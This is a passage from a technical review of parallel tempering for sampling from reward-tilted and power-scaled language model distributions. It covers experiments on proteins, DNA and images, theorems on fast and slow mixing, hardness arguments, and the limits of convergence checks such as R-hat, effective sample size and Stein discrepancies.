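He et al. counted a problem as solved if any of several responses was correct. Sequential Monte Carlo solved more problems when there were few responses, but it gained little from extra ones because many were near copies. Replica exchange overtook it as the number of responses grew, and He et al. conclude that replica exchange preserves more diversity. Part of replica exchange's improvement may instead come from running the chain longer, since they took responses in the order the chain produced them. Diversity also doesn't show that each kind of response appears in the right proportion.

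### Tempering an external reward

Both text studies build their targets from the language model's own probabilities, without a separate reward model or safety penalty, so their evidence mainly concerns the power distribution. Studies of proteins, DNA and images have tested tempering with an external reward.

In *Improving the Efficacy of Test-Time Steering in Masked Diffusion Models*, Lu, Lin and Wang (2026) used models that start with a fully masked sequence and fill in the positions. To revise a finished sequence, the program masks some positions again and the model refills them. The target is the reward-tilted distribution, and the ladder weakens only the reward. Hot replicas mask a larger fraction of the sequence at each step than cold ones, so they make bigger changes.

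The experiments used ten replicas. For proteins, the reward is a predicted stability score, and a design succeeds if this score is positive and the design is predicted to fold close to the intended shape. For DNA, the reward is how strongly the sequence is predicted to switch genes on. A separate classifier, not used in sampling, predicts whether the DNA would be accessible to the cell's machinery. The last row shows DRAKES, a model fine-tuned on these rewards.

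| Method | Protein stability score | Protein success | DNA activity | DNA accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 0.36 | 56% | 1.79 | 8% |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 0.66 | 64% | 4.15 | 40% |
| Tempering, random masking | 0.92 | 71% | 5.88 | 20% |
| Tempering, masking uncertain positions | 0.92 | 71% | 6.85 | 53% |
| Fine-tuned model | 1.10 | 79% | 5.61 | 93% |

Tempering achieved higher reward than the other training-free methods. On DNA it also exceeded the fine-tuned model, but far fewer of its designs passed the independent accessibility test. Lu and colleagues consider this consistent with over-optimising the reward, though they can't rule out a mismatch between the reward and the test.

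The two forms of masking show why reward is a poor test of sampling. Lu and colleagues prove that random masking leaves the target distribution invariant under their acceptance rule, and acknowledge that masking the most uncertain positions breaks this guarantee. Yet masking the most uncertain positions gave a higher reward than random masking on DNA, and almost the same reward on proteins.

The evidence that tempering itself caused the gains is also limited. A single chain scored 0.70 on protein stability, against 0.92 for the full method, but it lacked the other temperatures, the varied masking and the swaps, so the test can't separate their effects. Lu and colleagues compared methods with equal use of the diffusion model, but did not equalise the number of reward evaluations.

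Oh and colleagues used a better control to test their image sampler, which tempers the initial random noise. They generated images with FLUX.1-schnell and allowed every method 1,000 reward evaluations. The main control ran four independent chains at the full reward tilt and kept the one with the highest reward. One task required objects in given positions, and for this the sampler used the four-rung ladder described earlier. The other required a given number of objects, and the sampler used a wider ladder that divided the tilt by 1, 4, 16 and 64.

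On the counting task, tempering reduced the average error from 1.61 to 1.34. The error fell from 2.46 to 1.73 when the prompt asked for at least 25 objects, but rose from 0.76 to 0.96 on smaller counts. For object placement, the score that guided the sampler rose only from 0.363 to 0.376, while a separate measure of human preference rose from 0.83 to 0.95. The tests used just 60 images for counting and 50 for placement. Oh and colleagues plotted samples from a toy distribution with one large mode and eight small ones, and the samples from tempering looked closest to the known target. For the real image model, they measured only task scores.

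Jiajun He, Paul Jeha and colleagues presented CREPE at ICLR 2026. The method exchanges states between different stages of a diffusion model's generation, so it resembles the exchange between texts of different lengths more than a ladder of reward strengths. Lu and colleagues credit CREPE with improving diversity, and He and colleagues observed the same tendency in their text experiments.

### What carries over to text

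The swap rule for proteins, DNA and images is the same as for text with a reward-only ladder. The danger of over-optimising a flawed reward also applies to them, because it comes from the target and not from the type of generator.

In a local move, a masked diffusion model can change the middle of a sequence and keep both sides, whereas the text samplers described here must rewrite everything after the cut. The success of hot replicas on DNA therefore doesn't show that hot text chains would revise early choices as easily. The image sampler also uses the gradient of the reward to choose its moves, while the text samplers use only the reward's value.

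A text sampler could borrow an idea from the masked models by having hot rungs cut near the beginning more often and cold rungs cut nearer the end. This would leave every target invariant if all responses share one maximum length and each rung draws its cuts from a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the current response.

One advantage of ordinary language models is that they draw new endings from the exact conditional distribution given the beginning. The proof for masked models assumes that refilled positions are also drawn exactly, but these models predict masked positions independently of one another in each pass. Suppose the only valid pairs of letters are AB and BA, each with probability 1/2. A model that fills both positions in one pass will write AA or BB half the time, even if its prediction for each position is perfect. Filling fewer positions per pass reduces this problem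 but requires more computation.

### A study that measured closeness to the target

Liang, Jia and Zhou (2025), in *Enhancing Gradient-based Discrete Sampling via Parallel Tempering*, tested tempering on distributions whose samples they could check directly, none of which was a language model. The simplest had 8 or 16 components on a 101-by-101 grid, which is small enough to calculate every probability.

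With 16 heavy-tailed components, the KL divergence between the target and the tempered samples was 0.019. The best single-chain method reached 0.029, and a basic one reached 0.077. Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by the square root of half the KL divergence, so the tempered samples were within about 0.10 of the target in total variation. With 16 Gaussian components, tempering was barely better than the best single-chain method, at 0.0213 against 0.0218.

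Liang and colleagues also sampled from restricted Boltzmann machines, small neural networks that define a probability distribution over binary images. They generated reference samples with a specialised sampler that exploits the networks' structure. Tempering came clearly closer to the reference than competing methods did on one of five image collections. On MNIST's handwritten digits, its lead over the best single chain was much smaller than the variation between runs.

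Direct measurement was especially useful here because their nonstandard swap rule uses each chain's previous state as well as its current one, so the usual proof of invariance doesn't apply directly. If the rule introduces a bias, the measured distances include it, whereas a task score could hide it or even improve because of it. The same test on a language model would need either the exact probabilities of all responses or a trusted set of reference samples, neither of which is usually available for long responses.

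## When does tempering still miss a mode or give it the wrong weight?

Parallel tempering can miss a group of good responses if the base model almost never writes one. A weaker tilt makes the program accept more proposals, but it does not make the base model propose rare responses more often. Similarly, theorems about tempering on other problems show that it is fast when every mode keeps a fair share of the probability at the hot rungs, but can be exponentially slow when an important mode has almost none there.

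### Barriers and rare modes

A barrier is a set of low-reward responses that a chain must pass through to get from one mode to another. Weakening the tilt lowers the barrier, as in the earlier example of five responses in a line.

Poor coverage is a different obstacle from barriers, as a small example shows. Suppose ordinary answers have total base probability 0.98 and reward 0, group A has base probability 0.019 and reward 4, and group B has base probability 0.001 and reward 8. At λ = 1 their weights are 0.98, 1.04 and 2.98, so the target puts about 20 per cent of its probability on ordinary answers, about 21 per cent on A and about 60 per cent on B.

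When every move redraws the whole response from the base model, tempering is no more likely to find B than a single chain with the same total number of proposals. B has the highest reward, so every rung already accepts it whenever the model proposes it, and a weaker tilt cannot raise the acceptance rate. At every rung, each proposal is in B with probability 0.001. A chain of 200 steps therefore misses B with probability 0.999²⁰⁰, or 0.82. Five rungs that take 40 steps each also make 200 proposals, so they miss B with the same probability. If each of the five takes 200 steps, the probability falls to 0.37, the same as for one chain of 1,000 steps. Swaps can carry B to the cold rung only after some replica has found it.

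A run that misses B splits its time between ordinary answers and A in the ratio 0.98 to 1.04. The split settles within about 100 steps, and the estimated weight of A is then 51 per cent, when the correct figure is 21 per cent.

A chain that has found B can still give it the wrong weight. Once in B, the chain leaves with probability 0.00068 per step, so it stays for about 1,480 steps on average. B's share of a 200-step run therefore depends mostly on when the chain entered. Over many 200-step runs starting from an ordinary answer, the last response is in B 17 per cent of the time instead of 60 per cent. A chain needs about 2,440 steps to come within total variation distance 0.01 of the target. Estimating B's share from a single run with a standard error of five percentage points takes about 115,000 steps. These errors shrink as the run gets longer, unlike the bias from truncated responses.

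Oh and colleagues make the same distinction for image generators, treating rare high-reward regions and trapping in local modes as separate failures. If a region has base probability ε and a reward advantage large enough for the target to favour it, the KL divergence of the target from the base distribution is at least of order log(1/ε). Methods that draw from the base distribution and reweight the results need a number of samples that grows exponentially with this divergence.

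### When partial success helps

The chain is more likely to find B if it can build a B response in stages. Suppose the base model writes a good opening with probability 0.02 and, after a good opening, a good ending with probability 0.05. Let A consist of responses with a good opening and an ordinary ending, and B of those with both parts good. A and B then have base probabilities of 0.019 and 0.001, as before. At each step the program tosses a coin to decide whether to redraw the whole response or only the ending.

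| Moves | Reward of A | Tilt strength λ | Average steps from an ordinary answer to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response only | 4 | any | 1,000 |
| Whole response or ending | 0 | 1 | 1,050 |
| Whole response or ending | 4 | 0 | 1,050 |
| Whole response or ending | 4 | 0.5 | 352 |
| Whole response or ending | 4 | 1 | 169 |

The improvement needs both the intermediate reward and the local edit. With a reward of 4 for A, the cold chain seldom leaves a good opening, so it can try many endings, each with a one-in-twenty chance of reaching B. The probability of missing B in 200 steps falls from 0.82 to 0.30. Without the reward for A, the chain usually replaces the good opening before it finds a good ending.

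The hot rungs are worse at finding B here because they discard good openings as well as bad ones. Theodoropoulos and colleagues state that extra replicas help only if their local moves mix faster than those of the replica that supplies the output. That condition fails in this example, and the computation would be better used on the cold chain. A ladder helps when following the reward leads to a dead end, such as an opening that earns four points but has no good ending. A cold chain keeps that opening too, whereas a hot one soon drops it and tries another.

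Oh and colleagues' image sampler can also follow the reward's gradient towards a rare region it has never visited, whereas redrawing text from the base model doesn't guide the sampler towards such a region.

### Conditions for fast tempering

Most theorems in this area concern a chain's spectral gap. In the long run, each step multiplies the remaining error by about one minus the gap, so a larger gap means faster convergence. In the example of A and B, the single chain that redraws whole responses has a gap of 0.0017. Theorists call a chain rapidly mixing if its gap shrinks only polynomially as the problem grows, and torpidly mixing if the gap shrinks exponentially.

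Woodard, Schmidler and Huber (2009), in *Conditions for rapid mixing of parallel and simulated tempering on multimodal distributions*, divide the possible states into groups, usually one for each mode. For a fixed number of groups and a number of rungs that grows at most polynomially, they prove that tempering mixes rapidly under four conditions:

1. At every rung, the local moves mix rapidly within each group.
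2. At the hottest rung, the local moves mix rapidly between groups.
3. Neighbouring rungs overlap enough within each group.
4. No group loses too much of its probability on the way from the cold rung to the hottest one.

"Enough" and "too much" allow for polynomial losses. If the groups are exact mirror images, they are equally probable at every rung, so the fourth condition holds.

One of their examples is a mixture of two normal distributions in M dimensions with the same spread. A chain with only small local moves takes exponentially long to cross between them. Tempering with M + 1 rungs mixes rapidly if the two components have equal weight, and 2M + 1 rungs are enough when one component is much heavier. Their ladder raises the whole density to a power, which evens out the weights, so a component with weight 0.001 has about 3 per cent of the probability at power 1/2. A small weight is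 therefore harmless on this ladder, provided the two components have the same spread.

The theorem describes how the running time grows, but its constants are far too pessimistic to certify a particular run. With two groups and five rungs, the lower bound on the gap has a denominator of about 20 million, and the other factors can only make the bound smaller.

### Why narrow modes are the bad case

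A companion paper by the same three researchers, *Sufficient Conditions for Torpid Mixing of Parallel and Simulated Tempering* (2009), shows what happens when the fourth condition fails. It defines the persistence of a group at a rung as the group's probability there divided by its probability under the full target, capped at 1. A group with low persistence has lost almost all of its probability at that rung.

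Their main example is again a mixture of two normal distributions with equal weight, but one is now narrower. Raising the density to a power β below 1 spreads both out and shifts probability to the wider one, because it covers more volume. The ratio of the narrow component's probability to the wide one's is roughly (σ₂/σ₁)^(M(1−β)), where M is the number of dimensions and σ₂ and σ₁ are the smaller and larger standard deviations. In 35 dimensions, with standard deviations of 5 and 6, the narrow component has 51 per cent of the probability at β = 1, 4 per cent at β = 1/2 and 0.2 per cent as β approaches zero.

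As the dimension grows, every rung fails, either because local moves almost never cross the barrier into the narrow component (β ≥ 1/2) or because that component has little probability left (β < 1/2). Woodard and colleagues prove that tempering is then exponentially slow for any number and choice of temperatures. The hottest chain can still mix well, because its distribution hardly includes the missing mode.

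The proof rests on an upper bound that applies to any ladder, including one that weakens only the reward. If the rungs' local moves are reversible, meaning that at equilibrium as much probability flows from x to y as back, then for any group S

gap ≤ 12 × the largest value, over all rungs, of persistence(S) × conductance(S).

Conductance here is the earlier quantity, the chance of leaving S in one step, divided by the probability of everything outside S. For group B with whole-response redraws, the two factors are:

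| Tilt strength λ | Probability of B | Persistence | Conductance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.0017 | 1 | 0.0017 |
| 0.25 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.14 | 0.0017 |
| 0.5 | 0.046 | 0.078 | 0.022 | 0.0017 |
| 0.75 | 0.229 | 0.38 | 0.0044 | 0.0017 |
| 1 | 0.596 | 1 | 0.0017 | 0.0017 |

The product is the same at every rung because each redraw lands in B with probability 0.001. At equilibrium, the conductance is therefore 0.001 divided by the rung's probability of B. Multiplying by the persistence cancels that rung's probability and leaves p(B)/π(B), the inverse of the coverage ratio. The gap is at most 12 times this, or 0.02, regardless of the number or placement of rungs. If B's base probability falls exponentially with response length while its target probability stays fixed, tempering with these moves is exponentially slow. The cancellation depends on redrawing whole responses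 from the base model, so rewriting only endings can do better, as in the staged example.

For text, a narrow mode can be a small set of responses that the target strongly favours over a much larger set. Power distributions create such modes easily. Suppose one response has base probability 10⁻⁶, and 10¹² others share the rest equally. At α = 2, the single response has weight 10⁻¹², and so do the others combined, since each contributes about 10⁻²⁴. At α = 4, the single response outweighs the others combined by a factor of 10¹². The hottest rung that keeps text fluent is α = 1, where a chain of base-model draws produces the single response once in a million draws on average. The two-token models of Zhou and colleagues have the same structure on a smaller scale, with one fixed completion and thousands of rare ones.

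### A mode that appears suddenly

Tempering can be slow even without two modes of visibly different width. *Torpid Mixing of Simulated Tempering on the Potts Model* (Bhatnagar and Randall, 2004) gave the first example in which tempering mixes slowly. The Potts model describes a magnet as a set of sites, each with one of several colours. In the paper's version, there are three colours, every site interacts with every other, and matching colours make a configuration more likely.

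At high temperature, typical configurations have about a third of the sites in each colour. At the critical temperature, configurations with one colour on two-thirds of the sites carry just as much weight. Configurations in between, with one colour on half the sites, are exponentially rarer than the evenly mixed ones at or above the critical temperature. So as the ladder cools, the mode with a dominant colour gains weight, but the chain must pass through these rare configurations to reach it. Bhatnagar and Randall prove that both simulated tempering and the swapping form of the algorithm take exponential time in this case.

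Woodard and colleagues explain this result by persistence. The set of configurations in which one particular colour has more than half the sites has exponentially small probability above the critical temperature, and near or below that temperature a single-site move almost never enters or leaves the set. With only two colours, the majority grows smoothly from an even split as the temperature falls, and tempering mixes rapidly if the number of rungs grows with the number of sites. If the number of rungs stays fixed, neighbouring rungs stop overlapping as sites are added, and tempering becomes slow even with two colours.

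The special kind of response in the earlier example has base probability e⁻⁴⁵. Closely spaced rungs help only after some replica has produced such a response, which takes about 3 × 10¹⁹ proposals on average if every move redraws the whole response.

Bhatnagar and Randall also proved that a modified algorithm is fast for their model. It keeps the swaps but changes the intermediate distributions, using what they had learned about the transition. So slow mixing on one ladder does not prove that every ladder will fail. But finding a better one may require knowing where the missing mode is, and with a language model the designer usually doesn't know that.

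### What the positive results assume

Several theorems show that tempering can overcome barriers even when the modes' locations are unknown. In *Simulated Tempering Langevin Monte Carlo II*, Ge, Lee and Risteski (2018) study a mixture of single-peaked components in d dimensions. The components may differ only in location and weight, and their centres must lie within a known radius of the origin. The algorithm combines simulated tempering with local moves that follow the gradient of the log-density and add random noise. It samples from a distribution within total variation distance ε of the target in time polynomial in d, the radius, 1/ε and 1/w, where w is the smallest component weight. The result also holds for densities within a constant factor of such a mixture.

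Earlier general bounds shrank exponentially with the number of modes. Ge and colleagues avoid this by splitting the target into overlapping distributions instead of separate regions. *Polynomial Mixing Times of Simulated Tempering for Mixture Targets by Conductance Decomposition* (2025) improves the dependence on the accuracy ε from polynomial in 1/ε to polynomial in log(1/ε), and keeps the bound polynomial in the dimension and the distance.

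These results concern simulated tempering, the single-chain counterpart of parallel tempering. Bhatnagar and Randall report a theorem by Zhongrong Zheng that fast mixing of parallel tempering implies fast mixing of simulated tempering, but note that the converse was unknown. A guarantee for simulated tempering therefore doesn't automatically apply to parallel tempering.

Dong and Tong (2020), in *Spectral Gap of Replica Exchange Langevin Diffusion on Mixture Distributions*, analyse parallel tempering directly, again with gradient-guided moves in continuous space. They assume each component is easy to sample alone and all modes lie within a bounded distance. For two normal components of small width ε in d dimensions, a single chain's convergence time grows exponentially in 1/ε². Adding one hot replica removes this dependence on ε, provided the hot temperature and the swap rate both grow like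 (1/ε)^d.

The required swap rate depends on how often the hot replica is inside a mode. That replica searches a large region more or less at random, so its chance of being inside a particular mode is about the mode's volume divided by the region's. For modes of width 1/100 in two dimensions, the required rate is of order 10,000. A second extra replica, with modes of intermediate width, cuts it to order 100 because each swap then has to bridge only part of the difference in width. In 100 dimensions, with one extra replica and modes of width 1/10, the rate would be of order 10¹⁰⁰.

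Theodoropoulos and colleagues cite this work when they suggest that swaps could exponentially speed up the discovery of better responses. The theorem supports an exponential speedup in crossing barriers when the dimension is fixed. It doesn't transfer directly to rewriting the endings of texts, where the analogue of the volume ratio may be extremely large.

### Why no sampler is fast for every reward

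The requirement that components have the same shape cannot simply be dropped. Ge and colleagues construct a density within a factor of two of a mixture of two normal distributions whose variances differ by a factor of two. The narrower component lies in a random direction, and outside a ball around it the density equals that of the wide component alone. An algorithm that only evaluates the density and its gradient therefore gets no information about the narrow component until it happens to evaluate a point inside the ball. Any such algorithm needs a number of evaluations exponential in the dimension d to come within total variation distance 0.3 of the target, whether or not it uses tempering.

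A reward-tilted language model can have a mode that is hidden in the same way. Suppose the base model writes n binary digits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, and a string gets reward 1 if it satisfies a given logical formula in n true-or-false variables and 0 otherwise. Finding a string with reward 1 is the satisfiability problem, a standard example of a hard search, even though checking any one string is easy.

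If λ = (n + 1) log 2, then exp(λ) = 2ⁿ⁺¹. When the formula has at least one solution, the solutions have total weight at least 2⁻ⁿ × 2ⁿ⁺¹ = 2, while all the other strings together have weight less than 1. The target then gives solutions at least two-thirds of the probability, so a sampler within total variation distance 1/6 of the target must return a solution at least half the time. We could test whether the formula has a solution by running the sampler 20 times and checking each answer. If it had one, the chance that every run missed would be less than one in a million.

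A sampler that achieved this accuracy in polynomial time for every reward would therefore solve satisfiability quickly, along with every other search problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can do this. The argument applies however the sampler works, including with any ladder, any local move and any method that doesn't use Markov chains. Ge, Lee and Risteski (2017), in *Beyond Log-concavity*, note that sampling without assumptions can even be #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions to such problems. Woodard and colleagues suspected in 2009 that sampling from distributions with very narrow peaks at unknown locations was hard for any method, and pointed out that tempering would then fail only where all other methods fail.

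If the sampler has no access to the formula and can only query scores, the conclusion holds without any unproved assumption. Suppose one string of 100 digits, chosen at random, has reward 1. Every wrong string gets the same score, so a wrong guess rules out only that string. After a billion guesses, the chance of having found the right string is below 10⁻²¹.

Partial credit makes many searches easier, but it does not remove the worst case. Suppose the formula is a list of conditions and the reward is the number of conditions the string meets. Every string that isn't a solution scores at least one point less than a solution, so the same λ gives solutions at least two-thirds of the probability. A sampler accurate for all such rewards would again solve every satisfiable formula.

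A better base model also helps with particular problems. If it often solves a certain kind of puzzle, the solutions have a fairly high probability under the base model, and even rejection sampling may find them quickly. A model that did this for every formula, and wrote each answer in polynomial time, would be the fast search algorithm that most computer scientists think impossible.

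## What do the usual convergence checks show, and what do they miss?

The usual checks can show that a sampler has not converged, but they cannot confirm convergence. Most compare one chain with another, or one part of a run with another, so they detect only differences among the responses that the chains have visited. They cannot detect a group of responses that every chain has missed.

This happens easily in the A-and-B example, where group B holds 60 per cent of the target's probability but the base model writes a B response only once in a thousand draws. Four independent chains of 200 steps make 800 proposals in total. The probability that none of these is a B response is 0.999⁸⁰⁰, or about 0.45, and in that case the estimate of B's share from every chain is zero.

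### Trace plots and the Gelman–Rubin statistic

A trace plot shows some number computed from the current response, such as its reward, at each step of the chain. A steady drift means that the chain is still moving away from its starting point, and a long flat stretch means that it is rejecting almost every proposal. Geyer's *Introduction to MCMC* gives an example of a slowly changing chain whose 10,000 steps carry about as much information as 50 independent draws. Its trace plot shows slow, wide swings. Geyer warns against plotting the running average instead, because it settles down even when the chain mixes poorly.

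A chain trapped in one mode can still produce a trace that looks converged. In *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) show two chains that each look stable alone but clearly occupy different regions when plotted on the same axes. They recommend running at least four chains and comparing them numerically.

The Gelman–Rubin statistic, R̂, makes this comparison. Take several chains of N draws each and compute the same number from every response. Let W be the average variance within a chain, and V the variance of the chains' means. Then

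R̂ = √( [ W(N − 1)/N + V ] / W ).

When the chains cover the same range in the same proportions, V is small and R̂ is close to 1, but V is large when the chains are in different regions. The current version of R̂ first splits each chain in half and treats the halves as separate chains, so it also detects drift within a chain.

Because V depends only on the means, the statistic can miss chains that differ in spread. Vehtari and colleagues simulated four chains of 1,000 draws, one with a third of the variance of the others. In 1,000 repetitions, the older R̂ never reached 1.1, the traditional threshold. Their version replaces each value with its rank among all the draws, and then with the matching quantile of a normal distribution, so that extreme values cannot dominate. It repeats the calculation on each draw's distance from the median, which reveals differences in spread, and reports the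 larger result. They also lower the threshold to 1.01 and acknowledge that the new statistic "can be defeated too".

R̂ would usually give a warning for the four chains that missed B, because they also move slowly between ordinary answers and A, and their means still differ after 200 steps. The warning would not be due to the missing B. A typical R̂ for the reward is 1.14, or 1.28 with split chains. Computing R̂ from ranks gives the same values, because the reward takes only two values among the responses found so far.

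When the chains run for longer, the typical R̂ without splitting falls to 1.1 at about 275 steps per chain, but in a third of runs all four chains still miss B. Reaching 1.01 with split chains takes about 5,200 steps per chain, and by then the chains have almost certainly found B.

The stricter threshold would fail if B were rarer in the base model's output. If the base model wrote B a hundred times less often and B's reward were 12.6 instead of 8, B would still make up 60 per cent of the target. Four chains of 5,200 steps would then all miss B with probability 0.81, and R̂ would typically be about 1.01.

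The result also depends on which number the program computes from each response. Suppose one chain produces only proofs by induction and another only proofs by contradiction, and both kinds have the same distribution of rewards. R̂ for the reward is then close to 1. For a variable that equals 1 for induction and 0 for contradiction, W is zero and V is not, so R̂ is infinite. Text has no natural list of coordinates to check, so the designer has to guess which features separate the modes. Length, log-probability and the final answer are reasonable candidates.

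### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would estimate an average as precisely as the chain's correlated draws do. For M chains of N draws each, it is

MN / (1 + 2 Σ ρ_t), with the sum over t = 1, 2, 3, …

where ρ_t is the correlation between values t steps apart. A small value reveals a chain that moves too slowly for its length. Vehtari and colleagues recommend at least 400 in total for four chains, which is 50 for each half-chain, before relying on R̂ at all. They also use differences between chains in the estimate. If the chains are stuck in different modes, the estimate falls to roughly the number of modes they have found, whereas an estimate from a single chain can be far too high.

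The estimated effective sample size can reflect only the kinds of move the chains have made. When all four chains miss B, the correlations between ordinary answers and A give an estimate of about 15 for the 800 steps. But for B's share of the true target, one effective draw takes about 1,200 steps, so the 800 steps provide less than one.

Each effective sample size also applies only to the quantity it was computed for. Vehtari and colleagues found that chains often estimate the middle of a distribution much better than its tails, so they compute separate values for extreme quantiles and for narrow intervals. Someone estimating the probability of a harmful response should likewise run the check on a variable that equals 1 for harmful responses and 0 for the rest. If no chain has produced a harmful response, this variable is always 0, and both R̂ and the effective sample size are undefined.

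The replicas in one parallel tempering ladder have different targets and exchange responses, so R̂ has to compare the cold rungs of several separate ladders. A full-length run by Theodoropoulos and colleagues has only 20 sweeps, so reaching an effective sample size of 400 would take at least 20 ladders, even if every sweep gave an independent draw.

### Longer runs and different starting points

Another common check is to double the length of the run and see whether the estimates change. This exposes slow drift and may also reveal what the chains have missed. If all four chains miss B in their first 200 steps, the probability that another 200 steps each will reveal it is 55 per cent. If B is a hundred times rarer, the probability is only 0.8 per cent, and the estimates before and after doubling will probably agree.

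Statisticians have disagreed about whether to run one long chain or several shorter ones. Geyer (1992), in *Practical Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, argued for basing all conclusions on one long run. In this example, one chain of 800 steps misses B exactly as often as four chains of 200 steps, because both make 800 proposals. The advantage of several chains is that they can start from different places.

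Different starting points help only if some are in B and others are not. Four starting responses drawn from the base model include a B response only 0.4 per cent of the time. But a chain can start from any text that has positive probability under the target, including text written by a person or another model. If one of the four chains starts in B, it has a probability of 0.87 of staying there for all 200 steps. The other three all miss B with probability 0.55, so the disagreement between chains is usually obvious.

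This is the most powerful of the simple checks when someone can guess what the missing responses look like, but it reveals the failure without correcting it. If no chain changes groups, B makes up 25 per cent of the pooled samples only because one chain in four started there.

Cowles, Roberts and Rosenthal (1997) showed that some ways of using convergence checks to choose how many early steps to discard can bias the estimates. They recommend using pilot chains to choose this number, then drawing conclusions from a separate long run.

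Discarding whole runs when their chains disagree can be worse. Suppose a program runs four chains of 200 steps from ordinary answers and rejects the run whenever some chains find B and others don't. It keeps the 45 per cent of runs in which no chain finds B and the 0.1 per cent in which all four do. In more than 99 per cent of the runs it keeps, no chain has visited B, which holds most of the target probability.

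### Checks on the ladder

Parallel tempering adds three checks: swap acceptance, overlap between rungs, and round trips. Swap acceptance near zero indicates a gap in the ladder. Jung and colleagues explain that when neighbouring targets concentrate on very different regions, the program rarely accepts swaps, and the rungs run almost independently.

High acceptance is much weaker evidence, and the acceptance rate can even rise when the replicas miss a mode. This table gives the long-run acceptance rates for a five-rung ladder in the A-and-B example. The middle column assumes that no replica has found B but the replicas have otherwise settled.

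| Neighbouring tilt strengths | Acceptance if no replica has found B | Acceptance at the true targets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.25 | 97% | 96% |
| 0.25 and 0.5 | 92% | 89% |
| 0.5 and 0.75 | 85% | 70% |
| 0.75 and 1 | 77% | 56% |

The ladder without B looks better at every pair of neighbouring rungs. B's share of the target changes rapidly with the tilt, so including B makes neighbouring distributions differ more. Without B, the rungs all have similar mixtures of ordinary answers and A, so swaps are easily accepted.

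Rung overlap measures how often two rungs produce the same responses. Dorman and colleagues take samples from one rung, calculate the probability that each came from the other rung given how likely it is under every rung, and average these probabilities. For two identical rungs with equal numbers of samples, the overlap is 0.5. Overlap near zero means the two sets of samples have almost nothing in common, so combining them gives unreliable estimates.

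This check has the same weakness. With only the rungs at λ = 0 and λ = 1, and equal numbers of samples from each, the overlap in the A-and-B example is 0.18 at the true targets and 0.34 when the samples lack B. Both values are far above 0.03, the cut-off that Dorman and colleagues use.

Counting round trips shows whether responses travel between the two ends of the ladder. It can reveal a bottleneck that acceptance rates hide, such as swaps that only exchange responses of the same kind. Theodoropoulos and colleagues plot a returned response that passed through every rung from the most exploratory replica to the output. This one example shows that a response can make the trip, but not how often responses do.

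Even frequent round trips do not guarantee coverage. If each trip brings back one fresh draw from the base model, 50 trips give 50 draws, and all 50 miss B with probability 0.95.

### A wrong target can pass every comparison

The checks so far detect slow movement, so a sampler that moves quickly around the wrong distribution can pass all of them. The truncation fault in the two-token model is an extreme case because, once the faulty sampler is stuck with the two one-token responses, each step is an independent draw between them.

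Once every chain has reached this state, R̂ tends to 1 and the effective sample size equals the number of draws. Chains started from different responses end up with the same distribution, and doubling the length of the run doesn't change it. In a ladder of such samplers, the program accepts every swap because both one-token responses have the same probability under the base model. Yet the distribution of the samples is at distance 1/2 from the power distribution with α = 2.

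Adding replicas does not help. Theodoropoulos and colleagues prove that the joint distribution of a truncating ladder stays at least 1 − Π(1 − m_k) away from its target, where m_k is the probability of a response longer than a chosen length under rung k's target. With four rungs and m_k = 1/3 at each, the bound is 0.80.

### Why Stein discrepancies can miss a mode

A Stein discrepancy compares samples directly with the target π and doesn't need the normalising constant Z. For a continuous variable x, it uses the slope of the log-density, s(x) = d log π(x)/dx, which doesn't depend on Z because log Z is a constant. If the samples follow π, the average of s(x)f(x) + f′(x) is zero for every smooth function f that satisfies mild conditions. The discrepancy is the largest absolute value of this average over a chosen class of functions.

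*Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions* (Wenliang and Kanagawa, 2020) shows why this fails when modes are far apart. Its example target has two normal components, the left with weight w and the right with weight 1 − w. Near the left component, the right one contributes almost nothing, so the density is approximately w times the left component's density. The log density there includes log w as an added constant, which disappears when we take the slope, just as Z does. The slope is therefore almost the same however much probability the component has.

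In one of Wenliang and Kanagawa's examples, every sample comes from the left component, but the target gives that component a weight of only 0.001. The total variation distance between the sampled distribution and the target is about 0.999. The Fisher divergence, which is half the average squared difference between the slopes of the two log densities, is only 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. They prove that the square root of twice this number bounds the Stein discrepancy for a standard class of functions, so the discrepancy is at most 0.002. The discrepancy is zero only when the distributions are identical, but it can be nearly zero when they barely overlap.

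Adding noise to the samples and raising the target to a power below one spread the components into each other. This made the measure more sensitive to a missing component, but it still couldn't reliably identify the correct proportions.

Text has no slopes, so a discrete version compares the probabilities of neighbouring responses, such as those that differ by one word. It has the same weakness, because multiplying the probability of every response in a mode by ten leaves all the ratios within that mode unchanged. Only pairs of neighbours in different modes would reveal the change, and well-separated modes have few or no such pairs.

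*Generalised Bayesian Inference for Discrete Intractable Likelihood* (2022) demonstrates this with mixtures of two Poisson distributions. The discrete Fisher divergence identified the correct proportions when the two components overlapped, but barely changed with the proportions when they were far apart. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) shows that methods that use more detailed local information, by matching higher derivatives of the log-density, have the same problem.

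### Strongly tilted chains on a small story model

In their rare-event study, Dorman and colleagues applied several of these checks to TinyStories-8M, a story model with about 8 million parameters. They generated 100-token continuations of one opening about a rhinoceros. They tilted the distribution by a readability score in one set of runs and by log-probability in another, towards both high and low values.

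They increased the tilt in ten stages for each direction, with 40,000 steps per chain at each stage. Each stage began from the last response of the previous one, so the chains started closer to their new target. They discarded the first tenth of each stage and all samples from any tilt at which the Gelman–Rubin statistic reached 1.1. For the readability score, about 7 million of 8 million completions remained, including 200,000 drawn directly from the model.

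The formula printed in their appendix gives the square of R̂, so a cut-off of 1.1 corresponds to an R̂ of about 1.05. This is stricter than the traditional threshold but looser than 1.01. The formula also doesn't split the chains or use ranks.

The chains with the strongest tilt towards hard-to-read text often got stuck in repetition. In one completion, a character's name became "ru" repeated dozens of times. The readability score rises with the number of letters per word, so one enormous word scores very highly, and the model also gives this strange text a high probability. Almost any new ending scores lower, so the chain rejects it. As a rule of thumb, Dorman and colleagues suggest keeping the tilt strength times the largest scores around one.

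R̂ can detect this failure when the stuck chains have different scores. But it would miss the failure if two chains were stuck in different texts that both reach the readability score's cap of 15. The number of repeated tokens, which Dorman and colleagues used elsewhere in the study to describe the rare completions, could distinguish such chains if it differed between them.

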